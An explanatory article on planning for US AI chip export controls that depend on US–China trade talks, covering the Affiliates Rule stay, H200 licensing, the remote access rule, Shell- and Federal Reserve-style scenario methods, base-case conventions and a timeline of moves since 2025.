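# Scenario Stress-Testing of AI Chip Export Controls That Depend on US–China Talks

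## Which chip controls depend on US–China talks?

Scenario stress-testing of artificial intelligence (AI) chip export controls is a way to plan for rules that may change. A government, chipmaker or analyst starts with the current rules, describes several ways they could develop, works out what each would mean in chips and money, and checks whether a plan still works in the bad scenarios. Planners need it because several US controls on AI chips have changed with trade negotiations between Washington and Beijing since 2025. Some will change on fixed dates in January 2027 unless officials act. Others have no date, and officials can loosen or tighten them at any time.

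### How the controls work

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Developers use thousands of them to train a model, which means adjusting its internal parameters on large amounts of data. They also need chips to run the finished model each time a user sends a request. A developer with more computing power, or compute, can train larger models, try more experiments and serve more users. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of the leading chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. The US government claims jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so US law still applies to those factories' output.

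The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters of a controlled item need a BIS licence for a stated product, quantity and recipient. On 7 October 2022, a BIS rule placed advanced computing chips under special controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts the rule's history. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster interprets the purpose since then as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for the most capable, or frontier, AI models.

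How strictly a licence requirement limits exports depends largely on BIS's review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Under case-by-case review, BIS and the other reviewing agencies judge each application on its facts, and may still refuse. BIS also has a presumption of approval for friendlier destinations. When BIS moved one class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it estimated that it would receive 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal.

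Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on where the chips are going and where the recipient has its headquarters. The most relevant of the country groups defined by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to a TechCrunch count cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by opening a subsidiary in Germany, for example. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that shipments to any firm with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country need a licence, wherever the firm is located, and that this has been the law since November 2023.

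### The measures in play in December 2026

| Measure | Legal form | Expiry | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule (US) | Interim final rule under a stay | 10 January 2027 | The rule takes effect again |
| Tariff truce (US and China) | Undertaking between the governments, which each side carries out through its own orders | 10 January 2027 | The undertaking lapses; rates depend on the orders then in force |
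| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 (China) | Published controls under suspension | 10 January 2027 | The controls apply again |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US (China) | Published ban under suspension | 27 January 2027 | The ban returns |
| Licence policy for H200-class chips (US) | Final rule, in force since 15 January 2026 | None | The policy continues; no chip leaves without a licence |
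| Remote access rule (US) | Interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026 | None | The rule continues; a deadline for existing data centres passes in February 2027 |
| Guidance to Chinese chip buyers (China) | Unpublished instructions | None | Outsiders cannot tell |

Two entries in the table are interim final rules, which bind companies immediately while the agency collects public comments and decides whether to revise them.

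Inaction has such different results because the measures depend on the talks in three ways. A stay is a government's temporary pause on a published rule, and it expires automatically unless extended. Licences depend on official discretion, since officials can approve more or fewer applications without changing the regulations. Informal Chinese guidance affects whether Chinese companies may buy what Washington has agreed to sell.

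### Stays that end by default

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. For years a listed company's subsidiary could often buy what its parent could not, if BIS had not listed the subsidiary too. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 ended that by extending the restrictions to any firm at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. The rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, after President Trump and President Xi met in Busan, South Korea (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, BIS, 2025).

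In exchange for the suspension, China agreed to suspend the worldwide application of the rare-earth export controls it announced on 9 October 2025. It also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. These materials are used in products including magnets, compound semiconductors and optical parts, and China dominates the supply of most of them. The firm judged that the general licences in effect removed controls China had maintained since 2023.

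The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule but never withdrew it. The first stay was to end on 9 November 2026, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end to 10 January 2027. The two governments had agreed in September to extend the truce, but BIS did not file the notice until 5 November, four days before the first stay was to end, so companies spent weeks with a political promise and no legal text. BIS also stated that it had not considered the public comments on the Affiliates Rule and would take them up in later rulemaking. Unless BIS issues something new before the stay ends, the September 2025 version will return in January, with any flaws exporters found in it.

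The suspension's end date is slightly ambiguous. In its summary, BIS extends the suspension "through" 10 January 2027, while the operative line stays the rule "until" 10 January. The difference will hardly matter because 10 January is a Sunday, so the first business day on which exporters would face the rule is Monday the 11th under either reading.

A further extension would be easy to issue. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, lets the agency make such changes without prior notice or a comment period, and the extension notice is a few pages long with a single operative sentence. But the rule would return without anyone deciding to reinstate it if the talks broke down, or if a government shutdown or a drafting dispute ran past the deadline. Scenarios that assume a leader must choose to re-escalate will miss these cases.

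The Chinese suspensions have the same structure, but they end on different dates. The pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls ends with the Affiliates stay on 10 January, while the pause on the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States lasts until 27 January. If the truce lapsed on 10 January, exports of those three metals could continue for another 17 days.

If the tariff truce lapsed, the rise in duties would depend on which tariff orders Washington had in force at the time, whereas ending the Affiliates Rule's suspension would bring back one specific rule. The chip controls still depend on the truce because negotiators have extended it together with the other arrangements, so a tariff dispute can lead to a chip supplier losing its exemption.

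### Licences for H200-class chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened direct sales of fairly advanced chips to China with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. The rule covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor one generation behind the company's best at the time. BIS now reviews licence applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming denial, but exporters still need a licence for every sale.

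BIS limits the class to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data travels between the processor and its memory. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a company cannot qualify by designing a new chip that falls just under the limits.

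Under the volume cap, the processing performance that an exporter ships to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The US total covers the same product, from the day it first went on sale there until the day of the application. A company that had sold 1,000,000 units of a chip in the United States could send 500,000 to China. Because the cap is cumulative and specific to each product, the limit for an older chip stops rising as American buyers move on to newer ones.

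Other conditions concern supply. The exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, or divert capacity at factories abroad from products for the American market. In a shortage, these requirements could halt sales even if policy did not change. The exporter must also confirm that no military or military-intelligence user will receive the chips or remote access to them. It must obtain the buyer's customer-screening procedures, describe the buyer's physical security, and list remote users who are located in China or six other countries or have parent companies there. Finally, an independent laboratory headquartered in the US must check every shipment on American soil, though it may do so by sampling.

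An application that includes neither the certification nor a commitment to supply it before export falls back under the presumption of denial. The presumption also applies to shipments that start outside the United States. Because of this rule and the testing requirement, a chip from a Taiwanese factory has to pass through the United States on its way to China.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds from H200 sales, but the regulation contains no payment term and no expiry date. Any payment the government collects therefore depends on some other instrument, and a model of a chipmaker's revenue should treat it as a variable that can change independently of the regulation.

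This policy depends on the talks because officials can vary so much of it quietly. They can approve applications slowly or quickly, and read "sufficient supply" strictly or loosely. BIS may also revoke a testing laboratory's approval "at any time and for any reason", and exporters that use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. BIS issued the whole policy without advance notice and can rewrite it the same way. An outside analyst who watches only for changes in the regulations would miss the smaller adjustments, which would show up first in shipment figures and in what chipmakers tell their investors.

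### The remote access rule

Chinese companies can get compute by buying chips or through remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, usually by paying for capacity. BIS had long held that remote access was outside its rules. It issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity is not an export, and repeated the position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Once direct chip sales were closed off, Chinese demand moved to remote access. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of AI chips, and the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that served customers in China, and partly to smuggling.

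The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule in November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which also directed BIS to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. If so, anyone forecasting the rule's future needs to watch the Treasury, which is also close to the trade talks, as much as the Commerce Department.

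The rule's main provision is a new licence requirement that applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. That is about 750 H200s at roughly 16,000 TPP each, a modest cluster by the standards of companies that train frontier models. The threshold appears to apply to all such customers combined, so ten Chinese clients with 80 H200s each would exceed it.

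BIS anticipated the obvious ways round. Several are set out in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026):

- Splitting the capacity between sites does not help if the sites form "linked data centers" that share workloads, even when the only link is digital.
- Putting a non-Chinese customer in the middle does not help if that customer trains or supplies models for a Chinese one.
- The requirement follows the chips after sale, so a data centre that takes on Chinese clients later needs a licence then.

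Exporters must also learn who owns or controls the data centre's customers. A&O Shearman treats a data centre's refusal to answer as a warning sign. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the same provision more strictly, as a presumption that the exporter knows of the forbidden use. Under either reading, the exporter must resolve the issue before shipping.

The one exemption based on type of use covers compute that serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as software that ranks products in an online shop or posts in a social feed. This compute needs no licence if the exporter files a report with BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. A Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting chips in Malaysia to rank its goods, but would lose the exemption if it also used them for a chatbot.

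The rule also now requires a licence to export advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China from those countries too high. Before November the requirement covered about 40 countries, by the count in Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and the Commerce Secretary may add more. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five new countries, provided that the exporter reports to BIS every month. An American cloud company can thus keep building in Johor, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for a licence. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American-owned data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese firms still needs a licence for its chips.

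BIS will review applications under the data-centre requirement case by case, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) and Legal 500. Washington could therefore restrict Chinese companies' rented compute severely or hardly at all under the same text, and could change its approach during the talks.

Several dates fall close to the January deadlines. Shipments already under way on 19 November may arrive under the old rules until 21 December 2026. Public comments close on 19 January 2027, nine days after the Affiliates stay runs out. Data centres already supplying significant compute to Chinese firms have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman notes that BIS did not define "significant volume" for these arrangements, though the 12 million threshold is the natural guess.

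Lawyers disagree with BIS about how much of this is new. In the preamble, BIS claims that its older controls always covered remote access when a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of the data centre's compute. It advises companies that read the old rule differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "contestable", and the National Law Review comes close to mocking them. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the statutory power to regulate the provision of computing capacity at all, and points out that BIS lobbied for a bill to expand its authority, the Remote Access Security Act. A court could therefore narrow the rule at a time that suits neither government, so the scenarios should include that possibility even though it has nothing to do with diplomacy.

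The same rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but it stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, so a control's presence in the code is weak evidence that anyone applies it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), published before the removal, noted that the scheme was still in the code.

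The truce did not prevent the remote access rule, which took effect ten days after BIS published its extension of the Affiliates stay. The rule was unchanged as of 2 December, when Dechert published its note. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, told CNN that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, and that sales of the next generation would face stricter procedures. Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Bloomberg for these remarks. It also quotes Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, who expects both parties to support chip legislation in the next Congress. A statute would remove some of these decisions from the negotiators' control.

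### Informal guidance to Chinese buyers

A US export licence permits a sale but doesn't require anyone to buy. Press reports since August 2025 have described Chinese officials telling domestic companies to avoid or limit purchases of Nvidia chips that the US government had cleared, partly to protect demand for Chinese-made processors. This guidance has no published text or end date, and it can differ from one company to the next.

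Annual direct sales of H200-class chips to China cannot exceed the smallest of three quantities: what the 50 percent cap allows, what BIS licenses, and what Beijing lets its companies buy. If Beijing allows almost no purchases, looser US licensing changes sales very little. Low sales alone therefore do not show which government is responsible.

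## What is a scenario stress test, and what counts as a base case?

The January deadlines mean a planner has to make assumptions about rules that nobody has yet renewed or dropped. The planner might predict what will happen, imagine several outcomes, vary one number, or test a plan against a bad outcome. These methods have different names, which people often use loosely.

### The vocabulary

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A useful one has a date and a probability, such as "There is a 70 percent chance that BIS will extend the Affiliates stay before 10 January 2027" (the 70 percent is illustrative). Once the date passes, anyone can check the outcome.

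A scenario is a coherent account of how several things could develop together, with no claim that they will. In one chip-control scenario, the trade truce lapses on 10 January, the Affiliates Rule and China's rare-earth controls return, BIS stops approving H200 licences, and Beijing tells its companies to buy Chinese processors instead. The parts must be consistent, so a scenario in which the truce collapses and H200 sales double would need a good explanation.

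In a sensitivity analysis, the planner changes one input and holds the others constant. For example, the US caps sales of H200-class chips to China at 50 percent of US shipments. For a chip with 1,000,000 US shipments, raising the cap to 75 percent would lift the ceiling from 500,000 units to 750,000. But if Beijing let its companies buy only 200,000, sales would not change, and the planner would learn that Beijing's limit was the one restricting them.

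The method works less well when inputs move together. The blog Futurescreening (2015) summarises research by Chermack and Coons on the papers of Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Shell. They conclude that Wack did not count changing a single variable as scenario planning, because in the real world one variable never moves alone. His objection applies well to chip controls, because Washington would be most likely to cut the cap during a dispute, when Beijing would probably be discouraging purchases too.

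A stress test needs a plan, a pass mark and a severe but plausible scenario. Suppose a US official wants American firms to acquire at least four times as much AI compute each year as Chinese firms do. The pass mark is then a compute ratio (American compute divided by Chinese compute) of four. For the scenario, the official assumes that BIS licenses H200 exports up to the cap, that Beijing lets companies buy all of them, and that overseas data centres easily get licences to serve Chinese customers. The policy passes if the ratio stays at four or above.

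In a reverse stress test, the official starts from a failure, here a ratio of three, and looks for combinations of events that would produce it. Perhaps H200 sales could not cause it alone but could in combination with rented compute and smuggling. This way, the search isn't limited to the worst case somebody happened to think of. But a determined planner can always find some route to failure, so someone still has to judge which routes are plausible.

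### Shell's scenarios

Wack's *Scenarios* (Harvard Business Review, 1985) describes how Shell's planners came to distrust forecasts. From 1965 the company used a planning system that looked six years ahead and unintentionally assumed more of the same. Wack argued that because forecasters usually assume tomorrow will resemble today, their forecasts are often right and earn trust in quiet years, but fail when conditions change, which is when managers most need them.

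His early scenarios were not much better. At Shell's French subsidiary, he and his colleagues combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, to get four scenarios, which offered managers only simplistic and conflicting strategies. An analyst of chip controls can easily repeat the mistake by combining "truce renewed or not" with "licences generous or strict" to get four scenarios, when readers already know that both things are uncertain.

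Wack responded by separating what is already determined from what is still open. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, an observer knows that the effects will reach Benares, far downstream, in about a week. Shell's planners looked for similarly predetermined events in the oil market by studying what each producing country wanted. They found that no country had both ample reserves and ample ability to spend the revenue, so the countries with the most oil to sell had the least reason to pump it quickly. They concluded that prices would rise sharply, though they could not say when.

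The expiry date of the stay on the Affiliates Rule is already determined. Whether BIS will extend the stay again is still open and depends on what the US and China want from each other in January.

In September 1972 Shell's planners showed top management two families of scenarios. In one, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when the producers' price agreement was due for renegotiation. The other described ways the world might avoid a disruption, and the planners built it mainly to show managers how unlikely their optimistic assumptions were. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than in the scenario. Wack was reporting on his own department, which is a reason to discount his account of its success a little, but he also admitted that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios.

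The planners then added what Wack called phantom scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. They did not believe these scenarios, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that did not arrive when expected. An exporter can do the same by estimating how much it would lose if it dropped its Chinese customers because it expected the Affiliates Rule to return, and BIS then kept extending the stay for another five years.

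Wack's second article, published two months later, opens with six scenarios by a well-known futurist, which he found beautifully written but "impenetrable". He had already conceded that Shell's own six scenarios of 1972 were far too many. The consultancy Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes him on the method's two purposes. The protective purpose is to anticipate risk. The entrepreneurial purpose, which he thought more important in the long run, is to discover options the company did not know it had. For example, a chipmaker working through the remote access rule might notice that American cloud companies can still build in Malaysia without a country licence, and shift its sales effort there.

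### The Federal Reserve's scenarios

Bank supervisors use scenarios to decide whether a bank has enough capital to absorb losses. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, tests the largest banks every year. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) sets out a baseline and a severely adverse scenario, each with paths for 28 variables from the first quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2029.

| | Baseline | Severely adverse |
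|---|---|---|
| Origin | Close to the average of private forecasters | A hypothetical global recession that begins when investors abruptly lose their appetite for risk |
| US unemployment | Rises to 4.6 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent | Rises from 4.5 percent to 10 percent by the third quarter of 2027 |
| Share prices | Rise by about 4 to 5 percent a year | Fall by about 58 percent in three quarters |
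| House prices | Rise gradually | Fall by 30 percent |

The Federal Reserve states that neither scenario is its forecast. It estimates each bank's losses, revenues and expenses under the scenario, calculates how much capital the bank would have left, and uses the results in part to set how much capital the bank must hold. In 2026 it projected nearly $708 billion of losses across 32 banks, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*. In the projection, the banks' highest-quality capital fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent before partly recovering. The Federal Reserve found that the banks could keep lending.

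For its severe scenario, the Federal Reserve sets the rise in unemployment from a published guide, then uses a small model of the economy to find paths for output, incomes and inflation that are consistent with it. No comparable model exists for a US–China dispute, but a planner can check for consistency by hand. In a scenario where the truce lapses, the assumptions about licences, Chinese purchases and rare-earth supplies should all be able to hold in the same month.

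The design of the Federal Reserve's stress test is in dispute. In September 2026 the board finalised rules that invite public comment on the scenarios every year and, from 2028, average each bank's two latest results. It expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half. Michael Barr, a board member, opposed them and warned that they would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility, according to the Brazilian news site TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Consulting industry about chip-control scenarios would probably raise a similar dispute, because exporters know more than officials do about supply chains but would also prefer the severe case to be mild.

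In a scenario stress test of chip controls, the planner builds scenarios as Shell did, from the parties' interests and the dates already fixed, and then applies a pass mark as the Federal Reserve does.

### Four conventions for the base case

The Federal Reserve takes most of its baseline from regular published surveys of forecasters. Export controls have no established survey of that kind, so a planner has to choose a convention for the base case. US budget analysts face a similar choice and have long argued over whether a baseline should assume that temporary tax cuts will expire on schedule or that Congress will renew them.

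Under the law-as-written convention, the planner assumes that every rule and expiry date will take effect exactly as published. Two planners who read the same notices will get the same base case, which helps when they work for different agencies or companies. But governments often depart from the text, as BIS did when it didn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In October 2026, a planner using this convention would have expected the Affiliates Rule to return on 10 November, but it didn't.

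Under policy as it stands, the planner assumes that governments will keep renewing the measures they have been renewing. This convention did better in the autumn, when BIS extended the stay to match the truce, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) recounts. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the truce extension had already raised expectations of a matching stay. But one successful renewal is weak evidence, and it added only two months to a stay that had originally lasted a year. The convention also misses new restrictions, so a planner who assumed unchanged policy in October would not have anticipated the remote access rule.

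Under the "most likely outcome" convention, the base case is whatever the planner judges most probable, given everything known that day. This is the only one of the four conventions that lets the planner take account of a bad meeting between negotiators or a leaked draft rule. But the base case then changes with the news, and two careful people can disagree about it. Even the most likely scenario can easily have less than an even chance of happening. If it needs three things to happen in turn, and each has a 60 percent chance once the one before it has happened, the whole sequence has only about a 22 percent chance.

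Under cautious exclusion, the planner counts no sale that depends on a licence BIS has not yet issued. For a suspended rule, the planner leaves out any order that would need a licence if the rule came back. The resulting figure is a floor. It keeps a company from promising investors money it may never receive, but it is a poor guide to how many chips to order from the factory. A company that plans for no sales will have nothing to ship if sales remain legal.

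A made-up example shows how much the conventions differ for the first quarter of 2027, which has 90 days. A company sells $1 million of server parts a day to a Chinese firm that is not on the Entity List but is 60 percent owned by a company that is. The sales need no licence while the stay lasts. In this example, the rule would bind from the day after a stay ends, and BIS would then refuse the seller a licence.

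| Convention | What the planner assumes | Days of sales | Sales in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law as written | The stay ends on 10 January and the rule returns | 10 | $10 million |
| Policy as it stands | BIS extends the stay past the end of March | 90 | $90 million |
| Most likely outcome | In this planner's judgement, BIS extends the stay for two more months and then lets it end | 69 | $69 million |
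| Cautious exclusion | Sales that would need a licence under the rule do not count | 0 | $0 |

The third row depends entirely on the planner's expectations, while the other rows would be the same for any planner. A planner who expects a longer renewal would write $90 million in the third row, and one who expects the talks to fail in January would write $10 million.

The labels also change with the convention, even though the possible outcomes are the same. If the base case is policy as it stands, the return of the rule in January is a downside scenario that costs the company $80 million. If the base case is law as written, the rule's return is the base case, and an extension is an upside scenario worth $80 million. Readers therefore need to know which convention the planner used to interpret a headline such as "the downside is $80 million."

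Law firms mostly advise exporters to prepare for the rule, however likely the firms think it is to take effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *BIS Rule Requiring Expanded Diligence Further Postponed Until January 2027* (2026) tells exporters to identify the licences they may need "when" the rule comes into effect, while Cassidy Levy Kent describes what companies would need to do "should" it take effect. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises companies to update their ownership checks and contracts now, and notes that BIS can reinstate the rule without further notice. The rule could therefore return before 10 January, although planners using any of the first three conventions would probably treat that as the earliest date.

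This advice makes sense because checking who owns a customer costs far less than an illegal shipment, but that doesn't mean the company should also budget for zero sales. A firm can sensibly use cautious exclusion for compliance and the most likely outcome for its sales budget, as long as it doesn't add figures from the two together.

### Upside for whom?

A scenario is an "upside" or a "downside" only relative to a base case, for a named party and by a named measure. Suppose American firms acquire the equivalent of 10 million standard AI chips in a year and Chinese firms acquire 2 million, for a compute ratio of five. If China also buys H200s equivalent to 500,000 standard chips and American purchases stay the same, the ratio falls to four. This is an upside scenario for the chipmaker, measured by revenue, but a downside scenario for an official who wants the widest possible American lead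 in compute.

Officials in the same government may also disagree. One focused on revenue would welcome the sales if Washington collected the 25 percent share that President Trump announced, and one who wants Chinese developers to keep using American chips might welcome them too. In China, the sales help an AI developer that is short of compute and hurt a domestic chip designer that hoped to supply it. Some scenarios are bad for nearly everyone. If the truce lapses and both sides' suspended controls return, the American exporter loses customers and American manufacturers face new trouble getting rare earths.

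Which assumption is cautious also depends on who is making it. A chipmaker is being cautious when it leaves H200 sales that BIS has not licensed out of its revenue plan. For an official worried about Chinese compute, leaving out those sales is the most optimistic assumption, and the cautious one is that BIS approves them and Beijing allows them. A government that copies its base case from a chipmaker's financial plan therefore treats an optimistic assumption as a cautious one.

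### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Planners disagree about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. The case for doing so is that a company needs them to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose the company in the example could spend $8 million to find other buyers for its parts and so avoid losing $80 million of sales. Without the precaution, it would lose its profit on those sales plus the value of any parts it could not resell. If that came to $20 million, the precaution would pay for itself when the chance of the rule returning exceeded 40 percent. If the company lost the full $80 million, the threshold would be 10 percent. The company must judge whether the chance is above the threshold, and a planner who refuses to give a number leaves the manager to guess one privately.

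Numerical probabilities also make loose thinking easier to spot. Words such as "possible" or "a real risk" can mean 5 percent to one reader and 50 percent to another, and nobody can later show that they were wrong. Probabilities for a complete set of scenarios that do not overlap must add up to 100 percent, so a planner who raises one must lower another. Over many dated forecasts, a manager can check whether events given a 70 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time.

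Shell's planners sometimes used probabilities too. One of their optimistic 1972 scenarios required large new oil reserves in every major region. The company's exploration staff estimated a 30 percent chance for each region separately, and only a very small chance of success in all of them at once. With three regions and independent odds, the joint chance would be under 3 percent. Wack called this the "three-miracles" scenario because it also needed two other strokes of luck. He described the family of disruption scenarios as the most likely outcome, which ranks it by probability without giving a percentage.

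The case against assigning probabilities to scenarios rests on their purpose. An article on Shell's history in Harvard Business Review (2013) argues that its scenarios were never really about predicting the future. Wack wanted managers to question their picture of how the oil market worked. If those managers are given three scenarios at 70, 20 and 10 percent, many will plan for the first and ignore the others, even though the 10 percent scenario may be the one that bankrupts the company. They are then back to relying on a single forecast, the habit Wack wanted to break.

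Another objection is that there is little evidence to base the probabilities on. BIS has faced one expiry of the Affiliates stay, which it extended. That single case is hardly enough to distinguish a 60 percent probability from a 75 percent one. The events also depend on a few people who respond to one another. If Chinese officials were certain that Washington would renew the stay, they might offer less for it, which would make renewal less certain. For an official inside BIS, the probability that the agency lets the stay lapse depends partly on that official's own advice.

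Each detail a planner adds to a scenario makes it less likely, although a detailed story often feels more convincing to readers. The exact scenario in which the truce lapses on 10 January, licences stop that week and Beijing halts purchases within a month has a tiny probability. It makes sense to assign probabilities only to broad classes of outcomes, such as "the Affiliates Rule is in force on 1 February".

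Stress tests avoid part of the dispute over probability. The Federal Reserve requires banks to survive a hypothetical severe recession without deciding how likely that recession is. But it still has to decide that 10 percent unemployment is plausible and 40 percent is not, which is a rough judgement of probability.

For chip controls, the arguments against assigning probabilities apply most strongly to long, detailed scenarios, and much less to single events with a date. A planner can and should put a probability, preferably a range, on whether BIS will extend the stay by 10 January. For a scenario that runs through 2027, it is usually more useful to work out how high the probability must be to justify acting, as with the company and its $8 million precaution. Two people who cannot agree on whether the chance is 30 or 60 percent may still agree that it is above 10 percent, which is enough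 for the company to act.

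## How have the controls moved with the talks since 2025?

Since April 2025, both governments have tightened, suspended and eased controls. The record is short, but planners can use it to rule out some assumptions, such as the idea that talks stop new controls.

The table covers the main moves on chips and the moves that negotiators traded against them, but it leaves out a great deal. China Briefing's running timeline, *US-China Relations in the Trump 2.0 Era* (2026), took about two hours to read by May 2026. A "reply" is the next step by the other government that officials or reporters linked to the move, but that link does not prove that the move caused the reply.

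| Date | Move | Reply | Days to reply | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Dec 2024 | US widens chip controls under President Biden | China bans gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 1 | China suspended the ban in Nov 2025, now until 27 Jan 2027 |
| 2 Apr 2025 | US announces worldwide tariffs | China requires export licences for seven rare earths | 2 | US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in Feb 2026; China's licensing continues |
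| 9 Apr 2025 | US requires licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | None aimed at the chip | – | US promised licences on 14 July, after 96 days |
| Late May 2025 | US restricts sales of chip-design software | Protest, then talks in London | A few | US lifted the restrictions in early July |
| 14 Jul 2025 | US promises H20 licences | Chinese officials discourage purchases | About 30 | None announced |
| 30 Sep 2025 | US publishes the Affiliates Rule | China widens its rare-earth controls | 9 | US stayed the rule after 41 days, now until 10 Jan 2027 |
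| 9 Oct 2025 | China widens its rare-earth controls | Trump threatens an extra 100 percent tariff | 1 | China suspended the controls, now until 10 Jan 2027; Trump never imposed the tariff |
| 8 Dec 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales | Chinese firms receive very few | – | Policy still in force |
| Jul 2026 | US restricts some foreign-made robots | China requires licences to export some robots | 120 to 150 | None |
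| 16 Nov 2026 | US issues the remote access rule | China threatens countermeasures | 1 | None by early December |
| 25 Nov 2026 | US proposes a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods | China reserves the right to respond | 1 | Proposal still open |

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025, but in its extension notice it gives both 20 and 30 September as the publication date. A planner who used the 20th would calculate that China took 19 days to reply instead of 9.

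### The H20 chip and the first rare-earth controls

In April 2025 the US and China were in a tariff war. China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths two days after President Trump announced his worldwide tariffs. Five days later the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with Biden-era limits.

The two governments agreed a 90-day tariff truce in Geneva on 12 May, and within three weeks each was accusing the other of breaking it. Washington complained that China was slow to issue rare-earth licences, while Beijing cited new US restrictions on chip-design software and a US warning against using Huawei's AI chips. Officials met again in London in June, and in early July Washington lifted the software restrictions. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government would grant H20 licences after all.

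In ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a written discussion from September 2025, specialists disagreed about why Washington had reversed itself on the H20. One contributor thought China's cutoff of rare-earth magnet exports had convinced Washington that Beijing held all the cards, a perception the contributor called false but effective. Another pointed to the administration's general suspicion of Biden-era policies, which led officials to question what the chip controls achieved and cost. The discussion also covered Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who appeared to have substantial influence with Trump.

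If rare earths caused the reversal, new Chinese restrictions on them should produce another American concession. If Huang's access and officials' doubts caused it, future controls depend more on who is in office in Washington than on what Beijing does. The US decision to allow H200 sales to China five months later fits the domestic explanation slightly better, because China had already suspended its newest rare-earth controls by then. But China could still reimpose them, so the evidence is not decisive.

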